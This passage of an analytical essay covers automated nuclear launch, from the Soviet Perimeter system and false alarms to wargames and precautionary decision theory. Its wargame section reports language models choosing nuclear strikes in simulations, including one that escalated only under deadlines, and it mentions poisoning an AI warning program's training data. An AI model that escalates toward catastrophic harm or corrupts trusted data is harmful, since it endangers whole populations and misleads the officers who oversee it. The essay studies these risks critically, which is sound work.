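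Russia appears to have kept the system. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's rocket forces in the 1990s, as saying that it functions and has been improved. He may have meant that it has better radios or that it involves humans less, and outsiders have no way to check.

### The proposal for an American equivalent

Lowther and McGiffin wanted the United States to consider a system in which the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They stressed that this would go far beyond Perimeter, which they likened to a "dead man" switch, because the AI would rely on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

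This difference makes their system much more dangerous. It would act on a judgement that missiles are in flight, which is where false alarms arise, while Perimeter waited for explosions. It would also have to choose how to respond, and a president who approves the responses in advance cannot foresee everything about the crisis.

The two were fairly candid about the weaknesses, calling AI's failures "numerous" and noting that a program can learn Go from repeated play, while nuclear war offers no such practice. They also set out three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate, adopt a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, or put its rivals under the same time pressure in the hope of an arms control agreement. They said their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, and that the choice among options was secondary. O'Brien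 (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

Speed can also make failures worse. An article in War on the Rocks describes the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day. If two rival states each had a fast automatic nuclear response, one system could react to a false alarm in a way that the other correctly detected as an attack, and the damage from the resulting exchange could not be reversed.

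### When a person decides in form only

A government can also automate most of a launch decision without choosing to. Suppose an air force installs a program that flags possible missile launches. Crews check its alerts by hand at first, and the program is right hundreds of times. Commanders then cut the time for checking and reassign the staff who did it. A few years later, the president still decides whether to launch, but he relies on a warning that nobody can verify in time.

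Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems, drives much of this process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that such deference can turn the person who makes the final decision into an observer of decisions generated by AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, a Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew, who had very little time to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

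However, automation bias may not be inevitable. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), players had more confidence in advice from humans than in advice from machines. But the crews in the example above stopped checking because they had spent years watching their tool get things right, and the players had no such experience with theirs.

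Distrust of computers can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was diving towards them.

An enemy could exploit either tendency. Schneider argues in a 2026 article on cyber operations that attacks on trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. An intruder who can make officers believe false data or doubt accurate data doesn't need to seize control of any missiles. The Federation of American Scientists adds that AI gives intruders more ways in. They could plant misleading examples in a program's training data, and the program's complexity might hide the damage.

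### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and established in about six minutes that the alarm was false.

On 3 June 1980, American displays again showed incoming missiles. This time a cheap computer chip had failed and was putting 2s into messages where there should have been 0s. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers doubted the warning because the number of missiles kept changing and differed between command posts. The sensors again detected no missiles.

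On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction to his superiors because the system was new, ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles.

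A simple program could probably have handled the two American cases if it had a rule to disregard any warning unless the raw data from two kinds of sensor agreed. Petrov's reasoning about American motives would be harder to automate, because it drew on knowledge from outside the warning system.

To put his reasoning in numbers, suppose a surprise attack happens once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once in ten. There would be 100 false alarms for every real one, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If a political crisis raised the rate of attack to once in ten years, the same alarm would have a 50% chance of being real. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, and only someone who knows the political situation can tell which applies. A program could take in political information too, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give it,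 and there are no past nuclear attacks to learn from.

People can easily give Petrov too much credit. He had no authority to launch anything, his superiors might have reached the same view, and the radars would have continued to show no missiles. He also said later that he had been far from certain. The record of false alarms is also bound to make human judgement look better than it is, because if officers had believed one of these alarms and a war had followed, few people would have survived to compile that record.

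### People and language models in simulated crises

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to study whether leaders would hand launch authority to a machine. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equal rival in two crises, one more intense than the other. Teams were randomly assigned to have a way to hack the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to learn that their own NC3 was vulnerable, both, or neither.

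Teams that feared for their own NC3 tended to let lower-ranking officers launch or to rely on automation, rather than rush to strike first as many scholars had predicted. The researchers found this worrying but saw a greater danger in teams that could hack the enemy, because overconfidence led those teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Schneider recalls that in many games, players who feared a total breakdown wanted to automate their launch capability completely. She found this more unsettling than delegation to officers.

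A rival's use of AI seems to be a weaker reason to automate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about the rival's level of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Together, the two sets of games suggest that officials are more likely to automate out of fear of losing contact with their own forces than to match an opponent.

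In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which one language model controlled eight invented nations for 14 days. Each nation could choose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three starting situations, ten times each. In the situation without any initial conflict, nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, or slightly more than one per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. All five models are long obsolete, and the researchers called their work a proof of concept.

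*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. At King's College London, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without knowing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player had chosen.

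The paper uses 95% for two different measures. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The other is the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached level 450 or higher on Payne's scale. Level 450 is a limited nuclear strike on a military target. But two of the higher options, 850 and 950, are only threats to destroy cities, so a game could count as nuclear use even if neither side had fired a nuclear weapon.

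The 95% figure corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond nuclear signals. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made one of the higher threats without prior nuclear use, which reduced the threat's effect. If these came from three separate games in which nobody fired, actual use would fall to 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale.

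The rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities counted for less until a player had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, but a player with these instructions had little reason to.

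The effect of deadlines is more relevant to NC3. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of games without one, where it usually held back. Someone who tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since those with deadlines also described different threats. Still, a launch decision under attack always has a deadline, so a test without one is weak evidence of how a model would advise a president.

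None of these experiments reproduces a real command system. Players can choose automation in an afternoon, but a real government would have had to build and test the system years earlier, with officers and rival departments free to object. Players also know that nobody will die. Their choices still reflect some real experience, because players bring their professional beliefs and tolerance for risk to the game, according to an article on wargaming in War on the Rocks. A language model playing the president has no professional experience, and in Payne's game it also had no staff to question its orders. A future warning system might not use a language model. These results therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability of machine launch, but they are a reason to test any advisory tool under time pressure before a command centre relies on it.

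### The case against worrying about machine launch

Sceptics argue that a president or dictator who controls nuclear weapons holds the greatest power in the state, and has every reason not to give it to a machine that might act against his wishes. Lowther and McGiffin themselves report that American leaders were reluctant to hand higher-order assessments and launch decisions to computers. However, a leader who expects to be killed has to leave the launch decision to a person or a machine. If he fears a coup, he may trust a computer more than his generals, because a computer has no political ambitions.

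A country has even less reason to automate launch if its nuclear forces can survive a first strike. The United States always has missile submarines at sea, and no known weapon could destroy all of them at once. Such a country can wait for the first explosions and retaliate days later, so it doesn't have to respond within six minutes. It still needs someone alive with launch authority and a working link to the submarines, but successors, airborne command posts and sealed letters can provide these without automation.

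States with fewer and more exposed missiles have a stronger motive to automate launch. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" probably refers to a standing order for officers, because no public evidence suggests that a computer would carry out the strike. But the law responds to the same fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and a government might later have a machine carry out such an order.

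Another objection is that worrying about machine launch distracts from human error. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state, which officials took 38 minutes to correct. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew six nuclear missiles across the country without knowing the warheads were real. Such mistakes can happen without AI, and the people who could prevent them have limited time and money. This is a good argument against spending heavily on defences that work only against an autonomous computer. It is a weaker argument against independent sensors, longer decision times and better drills, because these protect against both human and machine error.

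The scenario popular in films, in which a computer acquires launch authority and turns against its makers, may also be the wrong description of the risk. An inspector guided by it would look for a computer with the power to launch, find none in the American system, and declare the system safe. He would overlook the danger in an office where nobody now checks the radar data that three people used to check by hand.

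A government is very unlikely to give a computer standing authority to start a nuclear war in peacetime, because this would bring great danger and hardly any military advantage. A system like Perimeter, which somebody switches on during a crisis, is considerably more plausible. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and a state with few missiles and a frightened leader could have the same reasons to build such a system today. In the most plausible case, a person keeps launch authority but approves a retaliation because of a software warning that nobody had time to check. In 1979, American command posts received a false warning from software, but officers had the six minutes they needed to find the mistake.

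## How much caution a small or unknown probability justifies

An official who doesn't know whether the chance of a machine launch is one in a million or one in 100 still has to decide whether to support a ban. She needs a rule for how much caution is justified. Supporters of the precautionary principle offer it as that rule, but different versions of the principle would lead her to opposite decisions.

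### The parts of a precautionary principle

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in every version of the principle. A damage condition sets the kind of harm that matters, and a knowledge condition sets how much evidence must link an activity to that harm. If both conditions hold, people should adopt a remedy, which can be anything from research to a complete ban.

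The Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It covers only serious or irreversible harm, leaves open how much evidence is enough, and rules out only one excuse for delay. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as he doesn't cite scientific uncertainty as his reason.

The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is much stronger. According to the text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when an activity poses any threat of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and whoever proposes the activity has to prove that it is safe. Under this rule, an air force that wanted AI to assess missile warnings would first have to prove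 it safe, although too few false alarms have occurred to test it on.

Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can make a precautionary principle precise and keep it plausible. The Wingspread statement does not settle who pays for precautions, or whether a precaution means giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage or preparing to repair it. The hardest part to specify is the knowledge condition, which is how much evidence of harm it takes to trigger the principle. If the slightest indication is enough, every risky activity triggers it, but if good evidence is required, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases for which people wanted it.

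### Three rules and one example

Suppose a measure costs 1 and is certain to prevent a catastrophe that would cost 10,000. The table compares three rules at three probabilities.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss without the measure | Expected value | Expected value, ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | Reject | Reject | Pay |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | Break even | Break even | Pay |
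| 1 in 100 | 100 | Pay | Pay | Pay |

Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is a loss of 1 with the measure and 10,000 without it, so maximin selects the measure. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, it would select the measure even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, and even if the measure meant a loss of 9,999.

The cut-off changes nothing in this table, because the measure already fails the expected-value test at one in a million. It matters when the loss is larger. If the loss were 10 million, the expected loss at one in a million would be 10, and the measure would pass the test. The cut-off would still rule it out, however large the loss became.

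Few people would accept maximin as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. This holds even if each option has a 99% chance of its better result, which makes the averages 6.99 and 14.9.

Maximin can also forbid precautions. If the measure in the table might fail, its worst outcome is that people pay for it and suffer the catastrophe anyway, a loss of 10,001, so maximin rejects it at every probability. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a chemical might save a dying lake or might do nothing, and would harm the animals that drink there. The worst case is a treated lake that dies anyway, so maximin rules out the treatment. Hansson regards leaving the lake alone as the precautionary choice.

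Other writers prefer minimax regret. This rule measures regret as the gap between a result and the best one achievable in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In Hansson's example, the lake's death counts as −12 and the chemical's side effects as −5. Treating the lake unnecessarily brings a regret of 5, while leaving a lake that treatment would have saved brings a regret of 12 − 5, or 7, so the rule favours treatment. It also favours the fallible measure in the table, where the largest regret is 1 from adopting the measure and 9,999 from not adopting it. Maximin rejects such measures, which is a serious point against using it to justify precaution, since almost every real safeguard can fail, including a ban that a rival might break. But minimax regret ignores probabilities too, so it would favour the measure even at a probability of one in a trillion.

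### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks that maximin is reasonable in a narrow class of cases. In 2006 he set out four conditions, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
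- Those outcomes are realistic.

No case in the table meets the first condition, because each probability is known. But the official knows only that the chance is between one in a million and one in 100. Her expected loss could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100, so she can't use expected value to decide until she picks a probability. Under Gardiner's principle, she should pay, as long as losing 1 matters little to her.

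A ban on giving machines launch authority fits these conditions fairly well for a country whose forces can survive a first strike. There is no record of machine launches, such a country gives up little by adopting the ban, the feared outcome is unacceptable, and past false alarms show that it could realistically happen. The ban fits them less well for a government that wants automation as a precaution against a strike on its leadership, because automating and not automating could each end in catastrophe.

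Halting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, does not easily meet the second condition, because people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition as applying to outcomes so bad that no gain can outweigh them, and extinction is the obvious candidate. But people who drive to a restaurant accept a small chance of death for a modest pleasure, so even a terrible outcome doesn't seem to outweigh every gain at every probability.

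Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that real policy hardly ever resembles Rawls's thought experiment. Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options. Climate policy has many decision-makers, nobody knows in enough detail what a decarbonised energy system would look like, and the remedies are also risky. A government with an ambitious policy may lose office to one that does nothing, or may drive polluting industries abroad. A national halt to AI development could fail in similar ways. The objection has less force against a narrow measure such as forbidding machines to order a launch, which is at least a fairly well-defined option.

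Greg Bognar, another philosopher, thinks that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. If nobody knows the probabilities, he would treat the outcomes as equally likely and calculate the expected value. In the example, this gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of 5,000, so he would also pay. But his method depends on how he lists the outcomes. Listing "launch" and "no launch" gives a launch a 50% chance, while listing "launch by error", "launch by design" and "no launch" gives it a two-thirds chance. Hansson calls this kind of mistake the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats the real world like a casino with known odds.

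### Sunstein's objection and his own principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, rejects it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because it "leads in no direction at all". A strong principle forbids any step that might cause harm unless somebody can show that it is safe. Since every step might cause harm, including doing nothing, the principle forbids every option. For example, genetically modified crops might damage the environment, but banning them might leave people hungry. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein grants that precaution could do some good as "regulatory insurance", by drawing attention to neglected problems, but he denies that anyone can apply it to all risks at once.

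The economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein had attacked an unusual version of the precautionary principle, since most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that often no regulation had followed. When regulation did follow, it was mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

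These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but someone still has to compare the dangers on both sides. Steel's evidence may also understate the benefits lost through caution, because a person injured by a product can complain about it, while nobody knows who would have benefited from a medicine that a company never developed.

A related complaint is that societies can't afford to prevent every conceivable disaster. Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* lists asteroids, plagues, wars, ice ages and many others, and concludes that we have to weigh costs and benefits. This is a fair criticism of any rule that requires action regardless of cost. The article then suggests that burning less coal might reduce snowfall over Greenland and so *raise* sea levels, and that we should "know for sure" before acting. This argument applies a precautionary principle to the remedy instead of the danger,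 and requires very little evidence that the remedy would do harm.

Sunstein still supported precaution against catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. Under his anti-catastrophe principle, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenario and prevent it, with a large margin of safety and by the least costly means. Limiting the principle to catastrophes avoids most of the paralysis that comes from taking precautions against every harm.

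However, the principle is least helpful when both acting and not acting could lead to catastrophe, as can happen when a government considers automating retaliation, or when preventing the worst case would mean giving up enormous benefits. Sunstein does not regard the problem as solved, and describes the closing paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists. The essay names AI as a possible case of Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for dangers without assignable probabilities.

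### Ruin

In an expected-value calculation, losing everything is just another large loss. In 2014 the risk writer and former trader Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors argued that total and irreversible harm needs a separate rule.

Their main reason is that small chances of ruin add up. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly stake all her money on a bet with a 99% chance of increasing it by 10% and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.089, so someone who maximises expected wealth would never stop. Her chance of still having any money is about 37% after 100 bets and 0.7% after 500. Her expected wealth stays high only because she would be extremely rich in the unlikely case that she never lost. Similarly, if humanity adopts 100 technologies that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, the total chance of destruction is about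 9.5%.

Taleb and his co-authors did not want such dangers judged by cost-benefit analysis. They wanted an activity's proponents to prove it safe. They limited this rule to harm that can spread through a whole system. They thought it applied to genetically modified crops but considered the harm from nuclear power comparatively limited.

Defenders of expected value can reply that the gambler should count what the money is worth to her rather than the number of dollars. An extra million dollars matters less to a billionaire than to a poor person, so ordinary expected-value reasoning can justify stopping without a separate rule. The gambling argument also depends on repetition, and the risk from a danger that people face only once doesn't accumulate.

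A more serious difficulty is that ruin can have several causes. Giving up a technology might leave humanity less able to stop a pandemic or an asteroid. A rule that forbids any chance of ruin would then forbid every option, which is Sunstein's objection again. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* answers that people have to think about precaution "in the round". Someone who stays at home forever to avoid traffic is not being cautious, because the lack of exercise will harm him. On this view, the sensible rule is to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin. This is useful, but anyone applying it still has to compare the chances, at least roughly.

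Read also argues that ignorance makes precaution more urgent. If climate models are unreliable, the damage could be much worse than they predict as well as much milder. This argument holds when damage grows faster than its cause. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming in degrees. Three degrees for certain would do damage of 9, while an even chance of one or five degrees would do an average of (1 + 25) / 2, or 13. But ignorance about how likely an event is does not raise the expected loss. Someone who thinks a 1% and a 3% chance of a machine launch are equally plausible has the same expected loss as someone who is sure the chance is 2%.

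Read presents his argument as decisive for choices with a "relatively small upside and open-endedly large downside". Giving a machine launch authority plausibly fits, but frontier AI as a whole fits only if one assumes that its benefits are small.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected value weights a loss by its probability, but a large enough loss can outweigh any fixed probability, however small, so the method doesn't reliably guard against far-fetched fears. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the possibility of an infinite reward in the afterlife makes it rational to believe in God.

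Suppose a stranger demands $10 and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people. His victim values a life at $10 million and thinks there is one chance in 10^20 that the threat is real. The expected loss from refusing is 10^12 × $10^7 × 10^-20, or 10 cents, so she keeps her money. The stranger then says he meant 10^15 people. The expected loss is now $100, so by the same reasoning she should pay. She could avoid this conclusion by dividing her probability by a thousand whenever he multiplies the number of people by a thousand, but it is hard to show that the probability should always fall that fast.

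One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This defeats the mugger, but the result depends on how people divide up a danger. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, officials who consider each year separately would always ignore a risk of one in a million a year. Over 50 years, that risk adds up to about one in 20,000, which is above the cut-off. A hundred companies could likewise each impose a negligible risk and together create a substantial one. The cut-off therefore has to apply to the total risk, over the whole period and from all sources. Even then, any cut-off is arbitrary, and a tiny difference in probability can determine whether a danger justifies an enormous effort or none.

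Another answer is to require a known mechanism. The philosopher Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on a similar requirement, that the threat must be realistic and not a "far-fetched fantasy". The mugger's magic fails this test, but the French academicians thought falling stones failed it too. The test can also be too easy to pass, because a clever person can invent a mechanism for almost anything. The lack of a known mechanism works best as a reason to lower a threat's probability drastically, except when there is direct evidence of harm.

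A third answer is to count opposite risks. Manson used it against what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a remedy. Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a familiar reply to Pascal, that God might punish people who believe out of self-interest. Likewise, the stranger might kill a trillion people only if his victim pays. The two possibilities cancel out only if they are exactly equally likely. If paying is even 0.1% more likely to save the people than to kill them, the stranger can name a number large enough to make up the difference. This answer is therefore most convincing when no evidence favours either side.

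None of these answers is fully satisfactory, but together they separate most real dangers from the mugger's threat. Automated launch is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because its mechanism is well understood, the Soviet Union built something close to it, and early-warning systems have produced false alarms. The opposite risk, that a first strike kills a state's leaders before they can order retaliation, is also real, and a state can examine it. A ban can be justified at a probability of one in 10,000, which is far higher than the chance that the mugger's threat is real.

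Going by published forecasts, AI catastrophe isn't a Pascal's mugging either. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is well above the probability of many dangers that governments regulate. Those forecasts may be badly wrong, but whether they are is an ordinary dispute about evidence. A single research project might lower the danger by only one part in a billion, but it is no more a mugging than voting is, because many small contributions can have a large combined effect.

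Some arguments about AI do have the form of Pascal's mugging. Suppose an advocate concedes that the chance of extinction may be only one in a trillion, but replies that 10^30 people could live in the future. The argument now depends entirely on the size of the stakes. A listener can reasonably refuse to support a costly measure on that basis, and still support it if given good evidence for a chance of one in 1,000.

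### Precaution in international law

Courts and treaties already apply precaution in some fields. It is included in treaties on climate change, biodiversity and marine pollution. A European Union court has treated it as a general principle of EU law that also covers health and consumer safety. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, without waiting for scientific certainty.

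Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their premise is that experts disagree about the probability but generally accept that it isn't zero. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, as its use in health and biotechnology suggests, and that it requires states to act with due diligence and to cooperate. They also link precaution to the right to life, which states must actively protect. This link is useful in practice because human rights bodies can already hear complaints, while it might be hard to find another tribunal with jurisdiction over the danger from AI.

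Druzin and colleagues cite much of the case against their position in their own footnotes. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law confines the principle to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also favour making developers prove that their AI systems are safe, but they admit that this interpretation of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal of the burden of proof from a precautionary approach.

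Their starting point, that the probability isn't zero, is also too weak, because the same is true of the chance that the mugger is telling the truth. The Law of the Sea tribunal's seabed chamber set a higher standard in 2011, when it tied the duty to take precautions to "plausible indications of potential risks". AI may well meet that standard, but showing this requires evidence about how a catastrophe would happen. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly reads the right to life as covering reasonably foreseeable threats, and governments would dispute whether extinction by AI is one.

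Even a successful claim might change little. A duty of due diligence does not specify whether a state must fund research, license developers or halt development, so a government could say that it had met the duty by taking the least demanding of these steps. It would also be hard to bring a claim against the two leading AI powers. China has never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States does not accept individual complaints under it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right binds all states as customary law, but a claim under customary law still needs a court that can hear it.

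The weaker reading of precaution, as a permission to regulate, has firmer support. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority of qualified and respected scientists when it sets health policy. A state that restricted dangerous AI products could use this reasoning to defend itself against a trade complaint, but it would be much harder to challenge a state that left them unregulated.

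## Whether to act now or wait to learn more

Uncertainty is sometimes a good reason to wait, although the Rio Declaration rejects scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. If scientists will know next year whether a danger is real, and a year's delay does little harm, a government may avoid an expensive mistake by waiting. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s and found that the prospect of learning more can be a reason to act sooner or to wait, depending largely on what people could not undo.

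### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions whose consequences become clearer later. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a dam. The dam is worth 100 if the valley is ordinary, but brings a loss of 80 if the valley holds a plant of great medical value. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected value of building now is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80, or 10, and building seems to be the right choice.

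But suppose botanists will finish a survey within a year, and a year's delay makes the dam worth 5 less. A government that waits will build only if the valley is ordinary, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 95, or 47.5. Without a survey, waiting would only postpone the dam, and its expected value would be 5. The difference of 42.5 is the option value, the worth of keeping the choice open until the botanists report. A government that maximises expected value will therefore wait, even if it isn't cautious by temperament, as long as it takes into account that it will know more later.

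The option to wait is worth more when the mistake is harder to undo. Suppose engineers could drain the reservoir and restore the valley, at a total loss of L for building the dam and removing it again. Building now would then be worth 50 − 0.5L, which is better than waiting if L is below 5. In that case, the government should build now and remove the dam later if it proves to be a mistake.

De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, describes the general structure. Someone makes a first decision *a*, receives a signal about the state of the world, and then makes a second decision. The value of *a* to a person who expects the signal is

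V(a, with signal) = V(a, without signal) + value of the signal after a

If a larger first step makes later information less useful, someone who expects to learn more should take a smaller first step than someone who doesn't. For example, a government that has already flooded half the valley can use the survey only to decide what to do with the other half.

De Lara finds that this effect holds for every possible signal only under a restricted class of preferences. In the simplest model, where the benefits of the two periods add up and the first decision doesn't constrain the second, expecting to learn more doesn't change the first decision. Arrow, Fisher and Henry got their result because the first decision did constrain the second.

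### When the cost of prevention cannot be recovered

Later economists, including Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck, pointed out that prevention can be irreversible too. A country that closes its coal plants early and builds replacements can't get the money back if the climate turns out to be less sensitive to emissions than it feared. As with the dam, investing now gives up the option to invest later, so expecting to learn more is a reason to postpone prevention.

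Acting early and waiting usually both have irreversible effects, so pointing to only one of them doesn't show which is better. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while a power plant lasts for decades, which favours early action on climate. The same comparison could easily favour waiting if the danger fades once people stop causing it.

In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found a case for early prevention that doesn't depend on irreversibility. Their society emits *a* now and *b* later, and each unit does an unknown amount of damage *x*. Its total satisfaction, as De Lara writes it, is

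u(a) + v(b − x(a + b))

Scientists learn about *x* between the two periods, which has two opposite effects on how much the society should emit now. It will be able to choose its later emissions well, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to limit emissions today. But it will also react more strongly to news, emitting a lot if the news is good, so its future becomes more variable and it has more reason to emit less now as a precaution.

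Gollier and his co-authors showed that the second effect outweighs the first if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the utility functions economists use most, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1.

In a simplified example, the coefficient determines whether expecting to learn raises or lowers the amount a society sets aside. The society divides 100 units between consumption now and later. Without learning, each unit set aside is worth 1 later. With learning, it is worth 4 after good news and 1 after bad news, which are equally likely. If satisfaction is the square root of consumption (a coefficient of 0.5), expecting to learn raises the amount set aside from 50 to 69. If satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption (a coefficient of 1), the amount stays at 50. With a coefficient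 of 2, it falls to 44.

Economists who model climate policy usually assume a coefficient between 1 and 2. On that assumption, expecting to learn more later justifies, by itself, the same amount of prevention now or slightly less. The case for acting early then has to rest on irreversible harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a threat has a 2% chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of damage. If nobody acts, the expected loss is 20 units. A safeguard built now costs 10 units and works 90% of the time, so the total expected cost of acting now is 10 + 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 12 units.

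The government could instead wait for a signal that shows with certainty whether the threat is real, and build an emergency safeguard for 50 only if it is. Write q for the probability that the late safeguard works. The expected cost of waiting is

0.02 × 50 + 0.02 × 1,000 × (1 − q) = 1 + 20(1 − q)

This is below 12 if q is above 45%. Waiting is therefore better even if the late safeguard costs five times as much and is little more than half as reliable, because there is a 98% chance that the government will never have to pay for it.

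However, this assumes that the signal always comes in time. Suppose the late safeguard works 90% of the time, like the early one, but the signal comes early enough to build it only with probability s, and otherwise the government suffers the full damage. Waiting then costs 20 − 17s, which is below 12 only if s is above about 47%. In the terms used earlier, s is the probability that the warning time is longer than the lead time.

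The choice also depends on how likely the threat is to be real. At 1%, acting now costs 11, which is more than the expected loss of 10 from doing nothing, so the government should wait whatever s is. At 10%, acting now costs 20 and waiting costs 100 − 85s, so waiting is better only if the chance that the signal comes in time is at least 94%. People who disagree about whether to wait may just disagree about whether the threat's probability is 1% or 10%.

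Real signals also produce false alarms. If a harmless situation sets off the signal with probability f, this adds 0.98 × 50 × f to the expected cost of waiting. With s at 100% and a late safeguard that works 90% of the time, the expected cost of waiting is 3 + 49f, so waiting is better than acting now only if f is below about 18%.

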